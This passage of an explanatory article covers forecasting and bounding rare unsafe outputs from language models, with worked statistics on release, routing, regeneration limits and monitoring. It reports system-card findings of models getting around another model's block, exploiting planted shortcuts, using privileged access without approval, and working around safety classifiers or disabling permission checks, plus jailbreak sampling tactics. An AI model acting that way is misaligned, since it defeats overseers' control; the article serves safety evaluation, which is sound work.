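| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | 1.3 | 74% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.996 instead of 0.017. Extending ln p itself in a straight line would also fail, because it would give a probability of 1 at 100,000 prompts and 100 at a million prompts.

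If the same line describes all the prompts, as assumed in the last two columns, the average unsafe rate is about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of that average comes from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts. A test set of 1,000 contains about one of these prompts, so the average of its results would usually be too low. Extrapolation can therefore help even an evaluator who only wants the expected number of unsafe outputs.

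The forecast is sensitive to the top few scores. If the top 0.1% of scores began at 0.0002, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.039. If they began at 0.00005, it would be 0.006.

Extreme-value theory doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight over such a distance. For example, the maxima of normally distributed scores also approach a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the scores' upper-tail probability keeps bending downwards. Jones and colleagues explain why the Gumbel family should apply by analogy with the power laws that describe how language models improve during training. Only tests can show whether the line holds from 1,000 prompts to 100,000.

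### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries from a single instruction. Jones and colleagues split the queries into separate evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then forecast the worst-query risk for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

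They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors in the table are average differences in orders of magnitude.

| | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the share of prompts above a set p | 0.8 | 3.7 |
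| Error in the chance of at least one, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The individual errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors would have no practical effect, because some of the true values were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's error barely changed.

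Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, but a method that estimated Q(n) exactly would fall below the actual maximum in about 63% of deployments. Compared with 63%, the 34% figure suggests a stronger tendency to overestimate Q(n) than they suggest.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes forecasting the risk over millions of queries from a test of a few thousand. The worst-query tests stopped at 90,000 queries. Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

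The largest reservation is that most of these tests measured the probability that the model would answer with one fixed sentence, or produce a keyword after the first part of that sentence, rather than the probability of any harmful response. Either probability can be computed exactly in a single run of the model, which made it possible to score 100,000 queries per substance. However, a harmful response can take many other forms, and the queries that make the fixed sentence likely are not necessarily the ones most likely to produce a harmful response.

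A smaller test came closer to measuring p(x). Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses, or sometimes 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per setting and counted a response as harmful if it contained the keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would not be exceeded. But the test covered only frequent failures, because 100 responses cannot show a p(x) far below 0.01. The highest estimates also tend to be too high by chance. If every query had a p(x) of exactly 0.01, the highest of 10,000 estimates from 100 responses each would usually be 0.06 or 0.07. The test could not reveal this error, because the deployment values were estimated the same way.

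The method also worked on prompts without any harmful request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under these prompts, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged the probabilities over ten questions, the baseline was about as accurate as the method.

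### Why the forecast errs high or low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies where the errors come from. One source raises the forecast for every model. The method plots the highest of 1,000 test scores as if one prompt in 1,001 reached it. That share is right on average, but the line uses its logarithm, and on a logarithmic scale the typical share is one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is off by only about 5%. The line therefore climbs too steeply at the top, and the error grows as the line is extrapolated further.

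The direction of the fit makes this worse. Jones and colleagues fit a line that predicts rarity from the scores and then invert it, which gives a steeper line than predicting the scores from rarity, unless the points lie exactly on a line. With 44 test prompts, 891 deployment prompts and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast equals the expected maximum score for 2.7 times as many deployment prompts. An evaluator can remove this average bias by plotting the scores at slightly different positions, but the random error remains.

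*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the same paper, calls overestimation the safety-favourable direction in its abstract. According to the later version, an overestimate of unknown size is not a reliable safety margin.

The direction of the forecast's error depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if the risk scores approach a ceiling, because the line continues past it, and too low if the scores rise faster than the line.

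The most dangerous case is a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In the worked example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that raises p to 0.5. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no such prompts, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test includes none, the evaluator would forecast a worst-query risk of about 0.017 when the true value is 0.5. Fitting the line better would not help, because the test scores contain no information about the trick.

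Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, a forecast from 44 prompts was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the actual maximum probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

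Forecasts on real prompts can also be too high. In another analysis of WildChat, using the smallest Qwen3 model and a similar score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

### Training a model to be more predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment from the test set and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error, which they call the forecastability loss. A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous, so they block any part of an update that would reduce it by raising a prompt's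 risk score. Without that block, and with a fixed split of the prompts, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Their main language-model experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Their training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training only to lower the risk reduced it less than 6-fold, as did applying a statistical correction to the original forecasts. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid with occasional traps, and their method reduced the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward. Adding a statistical correction increased the reduction to 52-fold for their method and 26-fold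 for ordinary training.

Part of this gain comes from making all the risks smaller and more alike, which shrinks the forecast error even if the tail is no straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the main method improved the forecast 185-fold, but the gain disappeared when Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the narrower spread. Another method, designed to change the model as little as possible, improved the forecast 4.4-fold, or 3.5-fold after the adjustment.

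In the first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts became more accurate, but the three models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked no longer gave usable answers to ordinary prompts and mostly produced asterisks. With the gentler method, Qwen3-0.6B answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 3.2.

All of this training requires examples of the rare prompts. It can make a model's response to a known kind of attack easier to forecast from a small test, but the experiments do not show that it helps with attacks that nobody has thought of. The experiments also cover only models with at most 8 billion parameters.

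### How much the wording matters

Users word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates with 25 rewrites per StrongREJECT request, which show how much wording can matter even though none was written as a jailbreak. Grok 3, a model from xAI, wrote the rewrites for 309 requests and refused the other four, which related to biological threats. The table shows two of the requests.

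| Request | Model | p(x), original wording | p(x), riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

These are extreme cases, since each compares one original with the highest of 25 estimates. Direct sampling could not confirm the lowest values. Some rewrites also changed the request. One left out the user's stated wish to trick a shop into a refund, and another changed beating up a neighbour to confronting him physically.

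If users chose each of the 25 rewrites of the xenophobia request equally often, Phi-4's average unsafe rate would be at least 0.19/25, or 0.0076. That is about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A benchmark that tests only one wording per request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the unsafe rate across the wordings people actually use.

Angell and colleagues then used the rewrites to test a forecast. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites in an evaluation set and the rest in a deployment set. If F(t) is the share of prompts with p(x) no higher than t, the chance that at least one of n random prompts exceeds t is

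1 − F(t)ⁿ

They estimated F(t) directly from the evaluation set, without fitting a tail. For instance, if three of 2,317 evaluation prompts exceeded t, the forecast probability that at least one of 1,000 new prompts would exceed t is 1 − (1 − 3/2,317)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 73%. The forecasts closely matched the results on the deployment set at several values of t.

The test was easier than a real deployment. Each request had 25 rewrites, and the split was random, so nearly every request had rewrites in both sets. The test therefore covered new wordings but hardly any new requests. Keeping all the rewrites of a request in the same set would have made it harder. The method also can't forecast a risk higher than that of the riskiest evaluation prompt. If no evaluation prompt's risk exceeds t, the forecast is zero for any number of future prompts. Jones and colleagues' line can extrapolate past that point,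 and Angell and colleagues suggest that importance-sampling estimates of p(x) could replace the fixed sentences used to fit the line.

### When real prompts differ from the test prompts

Except in one experiment on the password game, all these forecasts for new prompts assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling from past traffic or running a small beta test to approximate this. They also note that a beta test can't anticipate later changes, that attackers adapt to the model, and that people find new uses for it.

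Changes in user behaviour affect the three measures differently. Suppose one user discovers a prompt with a p(x) of 0.5 and posts it online, and 10,000 people try it. The worst-query risk stays at 0.5, but the expected number of unsafe outputs from that prompt rises from 0.5 to 5,000. An evaluator who forecast only the worst-query risk, even correctly, would not have predicted this increase.

Forecasts can be wrong even when the test prompts closely resemble real traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large deployment. In their proof, adding about two very risky prompts for every n ordinary ones is enough. In the password game, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, which made the squared forecast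 error 4.5 times larger.

A limit on how much the test and real traffic differ in the tail is more useful. If prompts above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in real traffic as in the test, the evaluator can allow for the difference by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 0.017 to 0.065. The factor of ten is hard to justify, because risky prompts are the ones the evaluator has seen least often.

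Random sampling from live traffic avoids most guesses about what people ask, but it takes a large sample to catch rare kinds of prompt. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs to sample about 3/r prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one prompt of a kind that makes up a fraction r of traffic. If that kind is one in ten million prompts, the sample must contain about 30 million prompts, each of which would then need its own estimate of p(x). A service that receives 3 billion messages a day would get about 300 prompts of that kind.

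Sampling suspicious prompts more heavily can reduce the work this takes, if the evaluator applies the inverse weights described earlier when estimating how rare each score is. But a filter trained on known attacks may miss a new one, so part of the sample should still be purely random.

None of these forecasts of p(x) started from a random sample of a service's whole traffic. Jones and colleagues used model-written queries, Angell and colleagues used rewrites of a benchmark, and the real prompts in Schwarzer and Niekum's tests had been marked as toxic or flagged by a moderation system. It is therefore still unknown how the upper tail of p(x) behaves among ordinary requests.

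Jones and colleagues propose repeating the forecast during deployment and tracking the highest p(x) so far as a running measure of how close the model is to failing. The forecast would then include new kinds of prompt as people began to send them. But the operator would have to estimate p(x) quickly enough to act on it, and a prompt that spreads within hours could cause thousands of failures before it appeared in a small random sample.

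## Using the estimates to decide on release and safeguards

Before an operator can use a forecast of 20 unsafe outputs a day, someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable. For one kind of unsafe output,

expected harm per day = messages per day × unsafe rate × average harm per unsafe output

If there are several kinds of unsafe output, the operator adds up the results for each kind. Suppose a service answers 100 million messages a day and produces an unsafe output 2 times in 10 million, or 20 a day. If these are insults and the operator can accept 50 a day, the tolerable rate is 5 in 10 million and the service meets it. If traffic triples, the tolerable rate falls to about 1.7 in 10 million and the same model exceeds it.

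If even one unsafe output is unacceptable, as with working instructions for a biological weapon, the operator has to limit the chance that any occurs. Keeping that chance below 1% over a year of 36.5 billion messages requires an unsafe rate below about 2.7 in 10 trillion. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take about 11 trillion responses with none unsafe, or 300 years of the service's traffic. At the price Broadwater gives for a small model, generating and judging them would cost more than $900 million.

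### Why testing alone cannot show extremely low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. They often require the most critical aircraft functions to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody could test software to that level. To show with 95% confidence that software meets the requirement, engineers would have to run it without a failure for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

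Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They pointed out that, without strong evidence from elsewhere, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. For a language model, a uniform prior on p gives the chance that the next m responses are all safe after n clean ones:

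(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Assuming a uniform prior, 10 million test responses with no unsafe outputs give about a 9% chance that a day of 100 million messages will also have none. That prior overestimated the risk for the AIRBench prompts, so the real chance may be higher, but the test isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

One option is to narrow the claim to the requests that could lead to the harm. If only one message in a million asks about weapons, the service receives 36,500 such messages a year, and the tolerable rate of harmful responses among them is 2.7 in 10 million. Showing that the model meets this rate takes about 11 million test responses with no failures, instead of 11 trillion. The smaller test is enough only if the other messages never lead to the harm and the test prompts resemble the real requests.

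Engineers can also add evidence about how a system works, such as a mathematical proof that part of it is correct. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such evidence in principle but doubted that anyone could use it to justify numbers this extreme. Engineers have less of this evidence for language models than for aircraft software, because nobody wrote the models' behaviour down as a specification.

Developers can also put several safeguards in a row and multiply their failure rates to estimate the combined rate. If a model responds unsafely once in 100,000 times and a filter misses one unsafe response in 1,000, the combined rate is one in 100 million if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot verify independence at such low rates. If 5% of the model's unsafe responses are of a kind that the filter always misses, the combined rate is about 50 times higher.

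Littlewood and John Rushby later found a case in which multiplying is sound. In a 2012 paper on two-channel systems, they considered a complex component backed by one so simple that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most the complex component's failure rate times the probability that the simple one has any fault. The simple component might be a short program that stops an AI agent from sending money without a person's approval, but it couldn't be a trained toxicity classifier, which certainly makes some errors.

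Developers currently assess the gravest harms by testing what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, explains that Astra reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability and that OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. A developer can test for a dangerous capability without knowing how often the model would misuse it, so it doesn't need trillions of responses. But the safeguards also need testing, and measuring their failure rates raises the same problem.

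### Releasing a model or holding it back

For harms with a tolerable rate well above zero, a release decision requires an upper limit on the average unsafe rate over the expected traffic. Underestimating this rate is the more harmful error, since a popular service could repeat the failure thousands of times before anyone corrects it. An estimate that is too high delays a useful model, but that harm is usually reversible.

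Suppose the target is at most 2 unsafe responses in 10 million, to be shown with 95% confidence. The smallest test that can show this uses 15 million responses and allows no unsafe ones, but a model with half the target rate would pass only 22% of the time. A test of 100 million responses can allow up to 12 unsafe ones, and the same model would pass 79% of the time. At Broadwater's price, the smaller test costs about $1,300 and the larger one about $8,400. Labelling is the harder part, because even a low false-positive rate would flag far more than 12 responses, and people would have to review them.

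An operator can also release the model in stages. If 1% of users get it first, the service collects 15 million real messages in 15 days, and the prompts match the distribution of actual use, at least for those users. Staged release exposes people to the failures being measured, so it isn't suitable where even one failure would be unacceptable.

Estimates of p(x) for individual prompts could improve these decisions. Angell and colleagues offer their estimates as a guide to deployment, and Jones and colleagues want developers to be able to act on a forecast before release. Their evidence comes from experiments on existing models, though, not from cases where a developer approved or stopped a release because of such an estimate.

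### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer choosing between two versions needs to know the difference between their unsafe rates under the same prompts, settings and judge, but does not need a precise value for either rate. The serious error is to replace a safer model with a less safe one that scored better by chance or because the test prompts favoured it. The number of responses per prompt can change which model looks safer, as the reversal between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed, so that number should reflect how often users will resend a prompt.

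Suppose a new version halves the unsafe rate. An 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level requires about 47 unsafe responses from the old version and 24 from the new one. If the old version's unsafe rate is 2 in 10 million, that takes about 235 million responses from each version. On difficult prompts that the old version fails 5% of the time, it takes about 940 from each.

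Comparing versions on difficult prompts is useful, but an improvement there may not carry over to ordinary traffic. A new version could halve failures on known hard cases but start failing on a common request that the old version always handled well. A smaller test on a random sample of traffic can catch such a regression if the regression is large.

### Sending risky prompts to a stronger check

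An operator may send some prompts to an expensive check, such as a large judge model or a human reviewer, and give the rest a cheap one. To do this, the operator needs a ranking of prompts by p(x) and an estimate of how much of the total risk comes from the top-ranked prompts. The serious error is to rank a risky prompt as safe, because it will get the cheap check every time somebody sends it.

If U is the expected number of unsafe outputs, c the share of them that comes from the routed prompts and d the share of those that the check stops, then

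unsafe outputs remaining = U × (1 − c × d)

In the service with 20 unsafe outputs a day, suppose that 1% of messages carry 90% of the risk and the check stops 95% of what it sees. The routed million messages produce 18 unsafe outputs and the check stops 17.1 of them. About 3 remain, counting the two from all the other messages. The result depends mostly on the concentration of risk:

| Share of the risk in the routed 1% | Stopped per day | Remaining per day |
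|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 17.1 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 18.1 |
| 1% (no concentration) | 0.2 | 19.8 |

Checking all 100 million messages would leave one unsafe output a day. In the 90% case, the 99 million extra checks would stop two more unsafe outputs a day. In the 50% case, even a perfect check on the routed messages would leave ten unsafe outputs a day.

The share c is how much of the risk the router catches on new prompts, and it may be far below what a perfect ranking would catch. The top 10% of Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen. If a router caught that share of a service's risk, about 15 of the 20 unsafe outputs would remain, even with the operator checking 10 million messages a day. The share is also hard to measure. In the 90% case, someone would have to find two unsafe outputs among 99 million messages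 that the router classified as safe.

The guarantee for lower predictive bounds is an average over all prompts, and it does not carry over to prompts selected for their high bounds. An operator therefore cannot rely on it when deciding which prompts get only the lighter check. Suppose the bounds hold for 92% of 100,000 prompts, which satisfies a 90% guarantee, and the operator selects the 8,000 prompts with the highest bounds. The bounds could fail for all 8,000 without violating the guarantee.

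The operator can instead fix the cut-off first and then test a fresh random sample of the prompts above it. If the operator samples one response to each of 30,000 such prompts and all are safe, the group's average unsafe rate is below about one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This bound is valid for the group that the router creates, but individual prompts in the group may have higher rates.

### Limiting how often a user can regenerate

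A limit on regenerations needs an estimate of p(x), or of the waiting time T if the responses depend on one another. Suppose p is 0.001 and every response is an independent draw. The chance that a user sees at least one unsafe response in k attempts is 1 − 0.999ᵏ. To keep it at or below 1%, the limit must satisfy

k ≤ ln 0.99 / ln 0.999 ≈ 10.05

so the service can allow ten responses. If a 10% chance is acceptable, it can allow 105.

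Underestimating p is more harmful than overestimating it. If p is really 0.01, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of ten responses is unsafe. If p is only 0.0001, the limit could have been 100 responses instead of ten, and the service has annoyed some users for little benefit.

Davidov and colleagues suggest using their measure to set usage limits. If the 90% lower bound is L, the service would allow L − 1 responses. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so the limit may be much too high for the riskiest prompts.

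Limiting how many responses a user can draw from one prompt lowers that user's chance of seeing an unsafe one. It doesn't change the rate per response, so a million responses to this prompt will include about 1,000 unsafe ones, whether 100,000 people draw ten each or 10,000 people draw 100. A user who wants the unsafe response can get around the limit by opening a new session or changing a word. To prevent this, the service would have to count attempts across sessions and treat similar wordings as the same prompt.

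### Predicting the risk or checking the response

All these uses of p(x) rely on a prediction made before the model responds, so they cannot identify which particular response will be unsafe. Refusing the riskiest million messages in the routing example would prevent 18 unsafe outputs but withhold 999,982 safe replies. Checking the finished responses to the same messages, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, would stop 17 unsafe replies and withhold about 1,000 safe ones. But the check delays every response it runs on, whereas the predictor of Davidov and colleagues runs once per prompt and needs no judge when it runs. It therefore makes sense to use the prediction to choose which prompts' responses to check, and to block only the responses that the check flags.

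When the judge flags a response, the service can refuse or generate another. Regenerating gives the judge more chances to miss an unsafe response. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are unsafe and the judge misses 10% of these, with no false alarms. Then 5% of requests end with an unsafe response if the service refuses after a flag, and about 9% do if it regenerates until a response passes. For a prompt with p = 0.001, the two figures are almost the same.

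*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks the response while the model is writing it. After each claim (roughly a sentence), a guardrail model scores the text so far. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the score for the most likely type of harm by a set margin, C-SafeGen deletes the claim and samples a new one from the same point. If it gets stuck, it disturbs the model's stored internal state to get more varied text.

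They add a statistical guarantee based on conformal methods. The guardrail scores responses to N calibration prompts, and a formula turns the average score into an upper limit on risk. If the average is zero, one of the two bounds in the formula reduces to

1 − δ^(1/N)

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ at 0.05, this is the bound from a clean test, about 3/N. The theorem reads as a limit on the risk of a single response, but the inequalities behind it limit only the average over prompts.

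Kang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests with attached text that an algorithm had optimised to break the models' safeguards. They set the tolerable risk at 0.10, and the average measured risk stayed below it in every setting they tried. Their method took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 when it reused earlier computations. Generating ten responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and had a higher average risk.

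One in ten is a reasonable target for prompts under attack, but it is 500,000 times the rate in the routing example, which is 2 in 10 million. To certify that lower rate, the method would need about 15 million calibration prompts, even if the measured risk were zero. AdvBench, one of the two benchmarks in the experiments, has 520 harmful requests, enough to certify a limit of about 0.6% at best.

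The guarantee also concerns the guardrail's score. In the standard set-up, the same model selects which claims to delete and measures the remaining risk, so a type of harm it doesn't detect would pass the check and leave the certified risk unchanged.

Kang and colleagues also state that, without the disturbed resampling, their method gives the same distribution as generating whole responses and keeping only those that the guardrail accepts, but the two distributions can differ. Suppose a model chooses between two acceptable openings with equal probability. The first leads to an unsafe second claim 90% of the time and the second never does. Regenerating whole responses would usually discard the first opening, but resampling only the second claim keeps it half the time. If the guardrail misses 10% of unsafe claims, about 24% of the final responses are unsafe with claim-by-claim resampling and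 8% with whole-response regeneration. Claim-by-claim resampling is faster, but it can be less safe when some openings make later unsafe claims more likely.

### Choosing what to monitor

After release, an operator needs to know where unsafe outputs are likely and how quickly they would detect a new source. Monitoring only the prompts that earlier tests identified as risky is a serious mistake, because unsafe outputs from other prompts would go unnoticed and the operator could mistake the lack of detections for safety.

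Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 responses a day. In a random sample from the service with 20 unsafe outputs a day, they would find an unsafe output about every 500 days. If they read only responses to the riskiest 1% of messages, which carry 90% of the risk, they would find one every five or six days.

Suppose a new trick spreads to one message in 10,000 and works half the time, producing 5,000 unsafe outputs a day. If the ranking rates these messages as safe, the reviewers of the riskiest 1% will never see them. If 2,000 of the 10,000 daily reviews come from a random sample, reviewers will see the first example after ten days on average, when the trick will have produced about 50,000 unsafe outputs.

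An automatic judge on all traffic can react faster, even if nearly all of its flags are false. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100,000 false alarms a day. If it catches 90% of the new failures, the daily number of flags rises by 4,500, while random variation would change it by only a few hundred. But a 5% rise in the false-positive rate, perhaps because users started discussing a violent news story, would add 5,000 flags, so the operator would still need people to review a sample of the extra flags. OpenAI now runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute.

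### What developers publish

Developers report many unsafe-response rates, but the prompts behind them differ greatly. The table gives examples from the September 2026 system cards.

| Test | Prompts or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, one response to a harmful request, no system prompt (Anthropic) | Clear violations in 16 policy areas and seven languages | 5.33% not harmless |
| The same on claude.ai, with its system prompt (Anthropic) | As above | 0.47% not harmless |
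| GPT-6 Astra, hidden instructions in outside content (OpenAI) | 1,810 selected attacks | 8.5% chance of a success within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work (OpenAI) | More than 54,000 internal tasks | About 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, monitoring of internal use (Anthropic) | Completions from Anthropic's own use | Evading safety controls in under 0.01% |

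The first two rows come from tests without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. If the published margins of ±0.73 and ±0.08 percentage points are ordinary 95% intervals for independent responses, they correspond to about 3,600 and 28,000 responses. Samples of this size are large enough to measure rates of half a per cent well. Estimating a daily count also requires knowing what share of real traffic resembles the test prompts. If that share were one message in 10,000, a service with 100 million messages a day would produce about 47 unsafe responses with the system prompt and 533 without it. Many of these would be mild because the grading is deliberately strict. For instance, it flagged responses that discouraged drug use but included details on safer injection.

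For some categories, Anthropic reports a harmless rate of 100%. That result supports an upper limit on the harmful rate of 0.3% if it comes from 1,000 independent responses, and 0.03% if it comes from 10,000. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If all 160 conversations were clean and independent, the limit would be 1.9%. But conversations from the same scenario share its risk, so they are not independent. Counting each scenario as one observation, 16 clean scenarios support a limit of 17%.

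OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from real conversations that its existing models had not handled ideally. The company says the error rates do not represent average traffic, and it runs the test without system-level safeguards. The benchmark can therefore show whether Astra handles these cases better than its predecessor, but not how many unsafe outputs it will produce per day.

Astra's record also illustrates that a model with no violations on a narrow test can still overstep its authority elsewhere. In one test, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to get around a second model's block on an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Another test planted a tempting shortcut in a very difficult hacking exercise. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Yet in the broader simulation of coding work, Astra sometimes used privileged access without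 clear approval. OpenAI warns that zero observed attacks do not show that the model would respect every limit on its authority.

The simulation comes closer to measuring the rate in real use because its tasks came from employees' work. But a fall of 53% is hard to interpret without the number of flags, since chance could easily explain a fall from 17 to 8 but not one from 170 to 80. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal use and notes that outside customers use the model differently.

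Anthropic's figure of 0.01% comes from actual use, though again by its own staff. The behaviours included working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks switched off. At that rate, a service that produces 100 million responses a day would have up to 10,000 such events a day. The figure is an upper limit, so the true rate could be much lower, but it could also be higher if the monitoring missed some cases.

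Results for repeated attempts show how the risk varies between scenarios. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that an automated attacker in coding tasks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt in every scenario had a 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, which a single-attempt rate could not show. For the same reason, the 8.5% figure alone does not determine Astra's chance of failure per attempt.

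### Attackers and ordinary users

Some critics object to judging alignment from ordinary use. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, rejects general claims about alignment based on counts of flags in mundane tasks, and makes the same criticism of Anthropic.

The argument is strongest for people who want the harmful output, because they search for a prompt with a high p(x) instead of drawing prompts at random. If a jailbreak works half the time, an attacker needs two attempts on average, while an ordinary prompt with a p of 2 in 10 million would take five million. An average unsafe rate measured before the jailbreak appeared would not reflect the failures it causes.

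Someone in distress may receive a dangerous reply without trying to defeat any safeguard, and a test that contains only jailbreaks would miss it. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and throughout 94% on claude.ai. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points, and the figures are not rates for real users because the conversations were simulated.

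Rare outputs can also help attackers directly. Angell and colleagues note that many jailbreak programs try a large number of wordings but sample only one response to each. Such programs could succeed with fewer wordings if they sampled more, and they could use estimates of p(x) to choose which wordings to pursue. At Broadwater's price, 10,000 responses from a small model cost less than a dollar. Anyone who can run the model and recognise a useful answer can therefore easily afford to keep sampling until they get one, even for a request with a p of one in 10,000.

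Evaluators should choose a test based on who causes the harm. People who ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks usually want the unsafe output, so the release decision should rely mainly on tests with determined attackers and many attempts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, for example, the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. For insults, or bad advice to someone in distress, the number of people harmed depends mainly on the unsafe rate in ordinary traffic, so evaluators have to measure the rate there.
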